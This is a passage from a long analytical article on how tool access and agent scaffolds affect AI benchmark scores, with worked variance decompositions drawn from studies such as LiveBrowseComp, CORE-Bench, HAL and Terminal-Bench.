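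share of errors removed = *a* − *b* × *N*/(100 − *N*)

If tools made 5% of Claude Mythos Preview's correct answers wrong, they would have to fix about 25% of its errors, not 18%, to produce the same two scores. A tester would have to publish the results for each question to show both effects.

It is also hard to change only the tools. In its run with tools, Claude Opus 4.6 could compact its working text and use up to 3 million tokens, so its gain includes the effect of a longer attempt. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with and without tools more cleanly, capping all HLE runs at 1 million tokens and not using compaction. Tools still removed 19% of the errors, which suggests that search and code account for most of the gain on HLE.

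The best settings may also differ between the two runs. On BrowseComp, Anthropic got better results from Claude Opus 4.6 with its separate thinking mode turned off. So a tester has to choose between identical settings, which isolate the effect of the tools, and settings tuned for each run, which show the best the model can do with and without them.

### Searching to confirm a guess

Tools raise scores much more on BrowseComp than on HLE, as one would expect, since BrowseComp tests searching. *LiveBrowseComp* reports pass@4 scores for six models with and without tools, all run in the same scaffold. The researchers are a team from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*.

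Tools raised MiniMax M2.5's score on BrowseComp from 44.5% to 73.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 20.4% to 69.8%. The final scores were only about three points apart, but tools added 49.4 points to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score and 28.5 to MiniMax M2.5's. They removed 62% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's errors and 51% of MiniMax M2.5's. The gains on HLE were far smaller. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 went from 50.2% to 58.2%, which removes 16% of its errors and is close to the Claude results.

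MiniMax M2.5's no-tools score of 44.5% is surprisingly high for a test whose answers are supposed to be very hard to find. The score allows four attempts, so the model can make four different guesses and would score lower with one. The Decoder leaves out this detail when it reports that the model solved 44.5% of the tasks from memory. MiniMax M2.5 is the smallest open model in the study, and leaked answers could explain why it did so well. But the other models also scored about 20% or more without searching.

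The researchers then tested what agents use search for. They took BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed library of documents and labels showing which ones support each answer, and removed every supporting document from the search index. The agents could still search, but they found only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't support the answer. The researchers compared the agents' results with those of the same models working without tools.

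| Model | No tools | Search without supporting documents | Share of no-tools score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 91% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 86% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 69% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 65% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 60% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% | 76% |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with none. Even without MiniMax M2.5, the average of the other five falls from 22.5% to 5.8%. This is an extreme case of *b* in the formula above, because the agents lost most of the answers they could have given from memory.

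*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents guess an answer from memory, search for confirmation, and drop the guess if they find none, even if it was right. For more direct evidence, the paper uses the search records to trace where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning rather than from a page it had retrieved. In later rounds the proportion passed 60%. When an agent did retrieve supporting evidence, it used that evidence within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time, depending on the model.

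The explanation is plausible, but an agent might have picked up a wrong answer from the misleading documents still in the search results, rather than losing confidence in its own guess. A search tool that returned nothing would help separate these effects. Abandoning a guess after a long search finds no support for it can also be sensible on the open web, where supporting pages usually exist. Guessing first can be efficient too, since BrowseComp's answers are easier to check than to find.

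*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested the effect of a guess more directly by giving agents a wrong one as a hint. Without the hint, Qwen3.5 gave that wrong answer 2% of the time and Nemotron 3%. With it, the rates rose to 10% and 21%, so most runs still didn't adopt the hint. Of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that adopted it, eight had the page with the right answer among their search results, but only three opened it. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that adopted the hint retrieved that page. The hint had no clear effect on which pages the agents retrieved overall, so it seems to have influenced their choice of answer more than their search.

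If agents rely on memory, their scores should fall on questions they can't answer from memory. The LiveBrowseComp benchmark has 335 such questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With tools, the 11 models in the main comparison averaged 28.0% to 43.2% over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both sets (31% and 30%), so the new questions don't seem to be harder for someone who has to search from the start.

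Some models' scores fell far more than others. GLM 5.1 was the best open model on BrowseComp but dropped from 68.0% to 33.9%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 models but dropped only from 51.4% to 37.6%, which put it ahead of GLM 5.1. The two rankings still have a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean the same order. A model's BrowseComp score is therefore a fair guide to how well it searches for new information, but a poor basis for choosing between two models with similar scores.

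### Many tool calls or few

A model that calls tools more often doesn't necessarily benefit more from them. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) covers 161 tasks in which agents interpret scientific images. Every model uses the same scaffold and can run code and inspect the images. A task counts as solved only if all three runs are correct (pass^3). Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

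In one task, the agent has to estimate a protein's molecular weight from its position in an image of a gel. GPT-6 Astra opened the image, enlarged it once and answered correctly in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the marker bands, drew reference lines and calculated the weight from the protein's position, reaching the same answer in 18 turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed images 20 times, then answered incorrectly. It seems to have measured the position of the printed label instead of the faint spot the label pointed to.

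Artificial Analysis also reports that more intelligent models tend to call fewer tools. The gel task suggests why, since a model that can read the answer from an enlarged image doesn't need to take measurements, while another may need them to do equally well. Making a weaker model use fewer tools wouldn't necessarily improve it, because it might lose the steps that compensate for its poorer vision.

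Every model in VIALS-AA had tools, so the results can't show how much the tools added. They do show that a model's making many tool calls is weak evidence that the tools raised its score by much. The extra work can also be expensive. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%, two points above GPT-6.1 Sol, but each task cost roughly 30 times as much. The cost difference reflects both the price of each model and how much work it does.

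### Which score describes the model

Some testers regard the no-tools score as the purer measure of a model because fewer things outside the model can affect it. The tester doesn't have to choose a search provider, a choice that changed GPT-5.6 Luna's score by ten points in OpenRouter's comparison. Changes to the web between runs can't affect the score, and the agent can't look up a leaked answer. The BrowseComp results also suggest that a high score with tools may come from good searching, a good memory or both, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

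Zoom AI takes the opposite view. It created its own HLE leaderboard partly because the official one leaves out tools, which it argues has caused widespread confusion about the best results. Zoom AI has an interest in including tools, since its ranking features its own system, which uses them. The objection is still fair if the aim is to find out what AI systems can do, because many people now use models that can search the web and run code.

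There is also good evidence that skill in using tools depends partly on the model. When Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 on BrowseComp at the same average number of tokens, the newer model scored about 20 points higher. Some of that lead may come from better recall, but LiveBrowseComp scores can't depend much on recall, and they still ranged from 28.0% to 43.2% with identical tools. A no-tools score doesn't measure whatever skill produced that difference.

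This skill doesn't always improve along with the rest of the model. The programmer Ronacher (2026) found in *Better Models* that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields when they called the editing tool in a coding scaffold named Pi. The edits were usually correct, but Pi rejected the calls and prompted the model to retry. Older Claude models didn't make this mistake. The problem probably matters less on HLE or BrowseComp, where a search request can be a single line of text. It also depends on how well the model and scaffold fit together, not only on the model.

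The no-tools score also depends on the prompt, the effort level and the token limit, and on BrowseComp it mostly measures how well a model knows or guesses obscure facts. It is the right score for judging how much a model can recall and work out by itself, for example because the model will run on a computer without internet access. To estimate how often a system will answer correctly when it can search and run code, the score with tools is the better guide, if the reader's tools are similar to the tester's.

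The difference between a model's scores with and without tools comes closer to measuring its skill with tools than either score alone, but it is smaller for a model that can already answer the questions from memory, as MiniMax M2.5's BrowseComp results show. A better test gives every model the same tools and asks questions that none of them can answer from memory. LiveBrowseComp does this for search, but once later models have been trained on its facts, its scores will reflect memory as well as searching.

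## Separating the model's share of a score from the scaffold's

LiveBrowseComp gives every model the same tools and scaffold, which is a fair comparison only if that scaffold suits all the models about equally well. A model that trails by ten points may be worse at searching, or it may work badly with that scaffold. Changing the scaffold for that model alone shows how far its score moves, but the other models' scores might have moved just as far. To tell which explanation is right, a tester has to run every model in the same set of scaffolds.

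### Running every model in every scaffold

In a crossed design, the tester runs every model in every scaffold on the same questions and repeats each pairing several times. Five models, five scaffolds and three runs give 75 scores. Each score is the sum of five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + noise

The overall mean is the average of all the scores in the grid. A model's effect is its average across all scaffolds minus the overall mean, and a scaffold's effect is its average across all models minus the overall mean. The **model–scaffold interaction** is a pairing's average score minus the overall mean and both effects. It is positive when a model does better in a scaffold than the sum of those three numbers. Noise is the difference between a single run's score and the average for its pairing.

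The tester calculates a part's share of the variation by squaring its value for every score in the grid, adding up the squares, and dividing by the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the overall mean. The shares for the model, scaffold, interaction and noise add up to 100% if the grid is complete and has the same number of runs for every model-scaffold pair. This is because the model effects sum to zero, as do the scaffold effects, and the interactions sum to zero along every row and column, so the cross terms cancel when the squares are expanded.

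The shares describe only why the scores in the grid differ, so a model share of 60% doesn't mean that the model earned 60% of the points. If all the models were equally good, the model share would be zero, even though no scaffold could answer a question without a model.

### A worked example from CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a scientific paper and asks it to reproduce specific results. The Princeton team that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of models and scaffolds, had tested models on it with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. In December 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. The team's post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, gives scores for three models in both scaffolds. These scores predate some grading corrections, which raised Opus 4.5's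 score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Average | Model effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | 60% | +9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | 53% | +2 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | 40% | −11 |
| Average | 39.7% | 62.3% | 51% | |
| Scaffold effect | −11.3 | +11.3 | | |

From these averages, one would expect Opus 4.5 to score 51 + 9 + 11.3 = 71.3% in Claude Code. It scored 78%, so the interaction is +6.7 points. The corresponding figures are −2.3 for Sonnet 4.5 and −4.3 for Sonnet 4, and in CORE-Agent all three have the opposite sign. The sums of squares are:

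model: 2 × (9² + 2² + 11²) = 412

scaffold: 6 × 11.33² ≈ 771

interaction: 2 × (6.67² + 2.33² + 4.33²) ≈ 137

The total is 1,320, so the scaffold accounts for about 58% of the variation, the model for 31% and the interaction for 10%. Each pairing has only one score, so noise can't be separated from the interaction, and the 10% includes both.

On these numbers, the choice of scaffold looks more important than the choice of model, but adding Opus 4.1 to the grid changes the shares a great deal. The HAL team reports that Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent, the best result in that scaffold, and almost ten points less in Claude Code. The lower score is consistent with 42%, or 19 of CORE-Bench's 45 tasks.

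| Models in the grid | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 60% | 1% |
| Those two and Opus 4.5 | 31% | 58% | 10% |
| All four, including Opus 4.1 | 32% | 31% | 37% |

Moving from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points, Sonnet 4.5's by 18 and Sonnet 4's by 14, but lowered Opus 4.1's by about 9. Among the three models that gained, most of the change counts as a scaffold effect. Including Opus 4.1 reduces the average gain and increases the interaction between model and scaffold. Opus 4.1 ranks first of the four in CORE-Agent and last in Claude Code, although only about two tasks behind Sonnet 4.

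The HAL team was unsure why the gap arose and offered two hypotheses. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but held back stronger ones. The first hypothesis fits the results, since both 4.5 models gained more than the two older ones. The second does not easily explain the result for Opus 4.1, which was the strongest model in CORE-Agent and so should have benefited from the switch to Claude Code. Running all four models in a third scaffold, with few instructions and no connection to Anthropic, would help to decide between them.

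CORE-Bench mostly tests whether an agent can install and run other people's software, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to their size on HLE. But adding one model to the grid could change the shares sharply on any benchmark.

### Shares from larger grids

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) used a much larger grid. It tested every combination of five open models and five scaffolds three times on each of 107 medical tasks, for a total of 8,025 attempts. The models ran on the researchers' own servers with the same one-hour limit per task. The tasks fall into four groups, and the paper calculates the shares separately for each.

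| Tasks | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Finding a fact in a long patient history | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| Workflows with clinical data | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Hospital administration in a web browser | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Average | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The patient-history tasks are the closest to BrowseComp, because the agent has to find a short fact in far more text than it can read at once. The scaffold matters most on these tasks, where it and its interaction with the model account for 40% of the variation in scores. The web is much larger than a patient's file, and these models are smaller than the ones that top BrowseComp, so 40% is at best a rough guide to what a similar grid would show on BrowseComp.

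Averaging three runs per pairing still leaves some noise, which inflates the measured interaction. In a grid of this size, noise alone should produce an interaction share about a third as large as the noise share. For the workflow tasks that would be about 13%, so the measured 14% is little evidence of interaction. For the patient-history tasks it would be about 4%, well below the measured 14%.

Much of the scaffolds' effect on scores came from whether the agent delivered an answer. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the share of attempts that ended with an answer differed between scaffolds by as much as 54 percentage points for a single model. On the questions that a model answered in every scaffold, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. When Qwen3.6 ran in the ZeroClaw scaffold, it hit the time limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculation tasks. Some agents gave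 their answer in the final message without writing it to the required file. Wang and colleagues counted those answers and found that reading only the file, as Harbor's GPQA setup does, would have changed the ranking of the scaffolds.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, also distinguish finishing a run from getting the right answer. They tested four models with each of four scaffolds and measured how often a run ended normally with output the grader could read. On that measure, the interaction between a given model and scaffold changed sign from one benchmark to another, so a scaffold that suits a model unusually well on one benchmark may suit it poorly on the next.

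Wang and colleagues also built a simple scaffold whose features they could switch off one at a time. Removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on the browser tasks by 18 points, nearly its entire score, because the model gave up much sooner. Qwen3.6's score didn't change. If one scaffold has a planning tool and another doesn't, that difference alone would change the gap between these two models' scores.

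### Why two studies of the same benchmark disagree

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. *How good is your harness?* (ICML 2026) measures how much of the variation in the benchmark's scores comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. It concludes that picking the best scaffold raises scores about as much as picking the best model. It also finds that some scaffolds work better with some models than with others.

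Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, reached a very different result on the same benchmark. Bulut analyzed 143 runs from the public leaderboard, covering 55 models and 45 scaffolds, and attributed 88% of the variation in ability to the model, 8% to the scaffold and 4% to the pairing of the two.

Part of the disagreement arises because shares of variance are based on squared differences, which exaggerates the gap between models and scaffolds. In Bulut's analysis, scaffolds have an 8% share and models 88%, but the typical difference between scaffolds is about 30% as large as the typical difference between models. Suppose an average system solves a task half the time. By Bulut's estimates, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise its chance to about 62%, and a model one standard deviation better would raise it to about 82%. A 12-point gain is easily enough to change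 the order at the top of a leaderboard.

The choice of models probably matters more. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% |
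| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% |

For this grid, the calculation from the CORE-Bench example gives shares of 88% for the model (the same as Bulut's figure), 2% for the scaffold, and 10% for the interaction and noise. With only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in the grid, the shares are 42%, 13%, and 46%. The model share is larger in the full grid because the weaker models do badly throughout it, so a buyer choosing between the two strongest models would learn little from the 88%.

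If *How good is your harness?* covered a narrower range of models than Bulut did, the two results could both be right. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own data. They compared how much scores vary across scaffolds for a fixed model with how much they vary across models in a fixed scaffold. In terms of the shares, that ratio is

(scaffold share + interaction share) / (model share + interaction share)

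A ratio above 1 means changing the scaffold moves scores more than changing the model. When Wang and colleagues included all five models, the ratio was below 1 for every group of tasks. On the patient-history tasks, it rose from 0.64 to 1.45 when they left out two of the models. They contrast their results with the 7.8 that Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Harness Card, found on coding problems with three leading models. For CORE-Bench, the same ratio is about 1.7 with three models and almost exactly 1 with Opus 4.1 added.

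Li and colleagues read the records of their runs to find out why the best scaffold differs from model to model. The scaffold Pi puts no time limit on the commands an agent runs, so a command that hangs can block the whole attempt. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands and did well with little support. Kimi K3 often requested a file edit without including the new content. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed action, and in 48 of the 55 runs it stopped for this reason, Kimi was repeating one of these incomplete edits. openJiuwen catches more of these errors, and Kimi did best with it on all three benchmarks in the study.

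These faults matter less on HLE, where agents rarely edit files, but a search agent can also repeat a malformed request or wait for a page that never loads.

### How well model rankings survive a change of scaffold

Many readers only want to know which of several models is better. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines how well leaderboards show this, using 29,923 task results from HAL. The data cover nine benchmarks, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, with each effort level counted as a separate model.

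Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from differences that would persist with new tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. For ranking complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 on all nine benchmarks. For ranking the models themselves, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. A leaderboard can therefore rank complete systems very reliably and still be a poor guide to which model is best.

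The formula for ranking models shows where the difference comes from. With *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds,

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *I*/*s* + *E*/(*t* × *s*))

Here *M* is the variance between models, *T* is the variance from some tasks suiting some models better, *I* is the variance from the model–scaffold interaction, and *E* is everything else. The formula omits the scaffold effect because a scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their ranking. Adding tasks shrinks *T*/*t* and *E*/(*t* × *s*) toward zero but doesn't change *I*/*s*, so even with unlimited tasks, reliability can't exceed *M* / (*M* + *I*/*s*).

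If the interaction variance is half the variance between models, reliability with two scaffolds can't exceed 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80, however many questions the tester writes. With four scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.89.

This limit matters in practice because HAL has only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a 300-task test of using live websites, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153, so another 300 tasks would barely help a reader judge which model is best.

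Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the order of the models, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was lowest on Online-Mind2Web, at 0.151, and highest on CORE-Bench, at 0.852. Agreement on CORE-Bench can be this high despite the reversal of Opus 4.1 because the estimate covers 34 models, many of them far apart in ability. Two scaffolds can agree on most of that list and still disagree about a few models near the top. The estimates are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench and 0.004 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web.

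Low reliability can also mean that the models are nearly equal, which lowers *M* even on a well-made test. Leading models tend to be close together, so their order is the hardest to establish.

For a general ranking of models, Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks. They project that this raises reliability from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. This is a good reason to use combined indexes such as Epoch AI's to compare agents' general abilities, but it doesn't show which model is better at BrowseComp questions.

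### Missing pairings and unclear labels

Most leaderboards lack many of the possible pairings of model and scaffold, because developers submit only the ones they choose to build. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, Bulut found that 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. If a strong score comes from a model and a scaffold that both appear nowhere else, the data can't show how much each contributed. The statistical method still splits the score between them, but the split depends mostly on the method's assumptions.

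Bulut estimated the shares from all 166 runs at 53% for the model, 38% for the scaffold and 9% for the pairing. Only 35 runs, covering ten models and ten scaffolds, come from the part of the leaderboard where each model appears in at least two scaffolds and each scaffold with at least two models. In those runs, the shares were 81% for the model, 14% for the scaffold and 5% for the pairing. These second estimates are more trustworthy, but with so few runs, the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

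Data errors can also have a large effect. Two of the original 168 SWE-bench runs had files that contradicted their published scores. One, a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported score of 69.6%, had every task marked as failed. Including those two runs would have made the variance of the pairings more than five times as large.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same leaderboard by comparing groups of runs in which two models were each run with the same two scaffolds. In six of nine tests, the interaction between model and scaffold was too large to attribute to chance. Bulut also found that the interaction is real but small on average. Neither study can show that a scaffold caused a difference, because developers choose models and scaffolds together and may put more work into some pairings than others.

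Scores can also depend on settings that the scaffold's name doesn't specify. Bulut found that separate submissions with the same model and scaffold names differed by more than measurement error allows, perhaps because they used different versions or numbers of attempts. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, reports that changing the scaffold lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points, but that a larger budget for each task removed the difference. The slower scaffold had mostly run out of time. In a crossed design with a single time limit, this would count as a scaffold effect, but a tester who set a longer limit might find no effect.

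The evidence is thinnest for tests of knowledge and reasoning. Harbor-Index, one of the collections that Hardy and colleagues used, has results for nine models in up to four scaffolds, but it covers only 18 of the 36 possible model-scaffold pairings. It also includes only eight questions from HLE and one from GPQA Diamond, far too few to calculate shares for either test. Without tools, the scaffold has so little to do that its share should be small. When the agent has tools, the scaffold's share on HLE is probably between its share without tools and its share on the patient-history tasks in *MedicalHarness*, depending on how much the agent searches.

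### Models trained for a particular scaffold

The decomposition assumes that a model stays the same in every scaffold, so its average score across scaffolds is a reasonable measure of its ability. But developers increasingly train models to use the developers' own scaffolds, and the HAL team warned that this may undermine its practice of testing every model in the same scaffold. A model trained on one scaffold's commands and error messages is at a disadvantage in a neutral scaffold, and its customers may never experience that disadvantage.

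Training can change a model's results far more in one scaffold than in another. Li and colleagues cite results from Polar, a method for training models inside existing scaffolds. One model gained 22.6 points from this training in OpenAI's Codex but only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, a scaffold made by the model's developer, perhaps because the model had already learned to use it well. According to Li and colleagues, *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, by Kim, Choi and colleagues, found that agents trained in a minimal scaffold in a simulated household got much worse when their tools changed.

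A developer's own scaffold isn't always the best one for its model, so a tester can't rely on it to find the model's best score. Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 49.2% in Claude Code and 57.1% in OpenHands. GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in Codex.

The phrase "the model alone" therefore has several reasonable meanings, and the result of a comparison can depend on which one is used. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 13 points on the average of the four common scaffolds, by 6 if each model runs in its developer's scaffold, and by 3 if each runs in the scaffold where it scored highest. If the tester picks OpenHands as the standard scaffold for both, Claude Opus 5 leads by 8.

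## What happened when only the scaffold was changed

Few readers of a launch table can rerun two vendors' models in several scaffolds to check whether a lead holds, but they can look up how much one model's score changed when testers changed only the scaffold. The published changes range from undetectable to more than 50 points. Most come from coding tests, where an agent reads files, edits them and runs commands over dozens of steps.

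### Large gaps

On SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult changes to real software, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Harness Card, took both scores from the leaderboard of Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. If both runs covered all of them, the plausible range for the 9.5-point gap, given sampling error, is about 4 to 15 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The gap is also about twice the 4.9 points between the best and worst of six leading models in the standard scaffold.

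HAL, the leaderboard behind the CORE-Bench comparison, has larger gaps between scaffolds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, costing about $40,000 in total. Most benchmarks had a scaffold designed for their tasks. On CORE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the team also tried a generalist scaffold that kept the same setup across benchmarks. The specialized scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, although the generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24.

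Zhang and colleagues quote three examples from the leaderboard, on SWE-bench Verified Mini. Switching from the specialized scaffold to the generalist one lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34%, GPT-5's from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's by nearly 48 points. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so the first two gaps have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. They are too large to be chance, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

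Kapoor and colleagues also recorded what each run cost. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper run scored at least as high as the most expensive one. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577, but their scores were within two points of each other. The ninefold difference in cost isn't due to the scaffold alone, because the models differed too.

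The team compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, higher effort gave an equal or lower score. The paper's abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the count doesn't show this because it includes ties. If extra effort had no effect, about half of the comparisons would come out lower by chance. The high setting for Anthropic's models was only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the result is a poor guide to the maximum-effort scores vendors now publish.

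### Gaps no larger than a repeat run

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether two companies' coding products beat its own general-purpose scaffolds. It compared them by the model's "time horizon", roughly how long a skilled person takes on tasks the model has an even chance of completing. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It compared these runs with its existing results for Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result, and for GPT-5 in Triframe, which generates several possible actions and rates them before taking one. To estimate the uncertainty, METR resampled its results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

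The products may have been at some disadvantage. People normally use them interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR also describes its adapters for both products as rough. Its preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so METR compared each product with the scaffold that seems to work better for its model. The token limit is less likely to have held the products back, since raising it from 8 million to 32 million tokens for Claude Code barely changed the time horizon.

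Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, once each. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The largest gap between scaffolds is four tasks, or 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18. This is weak evidence either that the scaffolds differ or that they are equally good.

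The gap in token use looks much larger. With Qwen, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task and Goose used 28,000, a ratio of about 40 to 1. That ratio is probably too high. Goose's total works out to about 13,000 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn, which is implausibly low for an agent that resends its instructions and the conversation so far at every turn. The counts for OpenCode and OpenHands include those repeated tokens. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust because Goose reports totals, but they also say that differences in how tokens are counted probably contribute to it.

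Whether 8 points is a lot depends on how much the score varies when nothing is changed. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this by rerunning their agents. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically switched 13% of the results between pass and fail. Changing the scaffold also switched 13%, while changing the model switched 26%.

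These flips mostly cancel out, but not completely. If a share *f* of *n* tasks flips between two runs, and flips in both directions are equally likely, then

standard deviation of the gap between two runs = √(*f*/*n*)

With *f* = 0.13 and *n* = 45, this is 5.4 points, so rerunning the same configuration can easily change its score by 10 points. With 445 tasks and the same flip rate, it is 1.7 points, and gaps above about 3.5 points would be rare.

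Liu and Han ran four of the models on 445 further tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds, the gap was small enough to rule out a true difference of more than 5 points. The clearest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. In 34 of Qwen's attempts in OpenCode, the last reply was cut off at that limit, and 33 of those attempts failed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, but the difference was less than 2 points on the larger set.

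Scaffolds also change from week to week. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of the coding tool Qwen Code with the same model, which they ran on their own server. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a ten-minute limit per task. According to *Don't Blame the LLM*, an article about the study, the releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, with no significant trend (a rank correlation of 0.21 with release order, *p* = 0.23). Token use nearly doubled over the same releases.

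Much of the 16-point range could be noise rather than an effect of the scaffold. If results flipped at the 13% rate that Liu and Han found, the scores of 35 identical releases would typically span about 11 points. The time limit may also have hidden some progress, since later releases made more tool calls and so had less time for each.

### Conversations and questions

Two studies cover tasks other than coding. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in the benchmark's four scaffolds, with one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 26.7 percentage points and changed the models' ranking.

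But 26.7 points is four tasks out of 15. Even if the two scaffolds differed only on those four tasks, the same scaffold would do better on all four by chance one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125). The experiment was too small for any gap it found to be significant, and the paper presents the results only as estimates. Its finding that the scaffold explains more of the variation than the model does is equally uncertain.

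GAIA is much closer to HLE with tools or BrowseComp. Its questions have short answers that an agent reaches by searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. The scaffolds were a ReAct loop, one in which the same model acts in turn as planner, actor and rater, and one in which the model writes a full plan before acting. The table gives the scores on the 86 harder questions.

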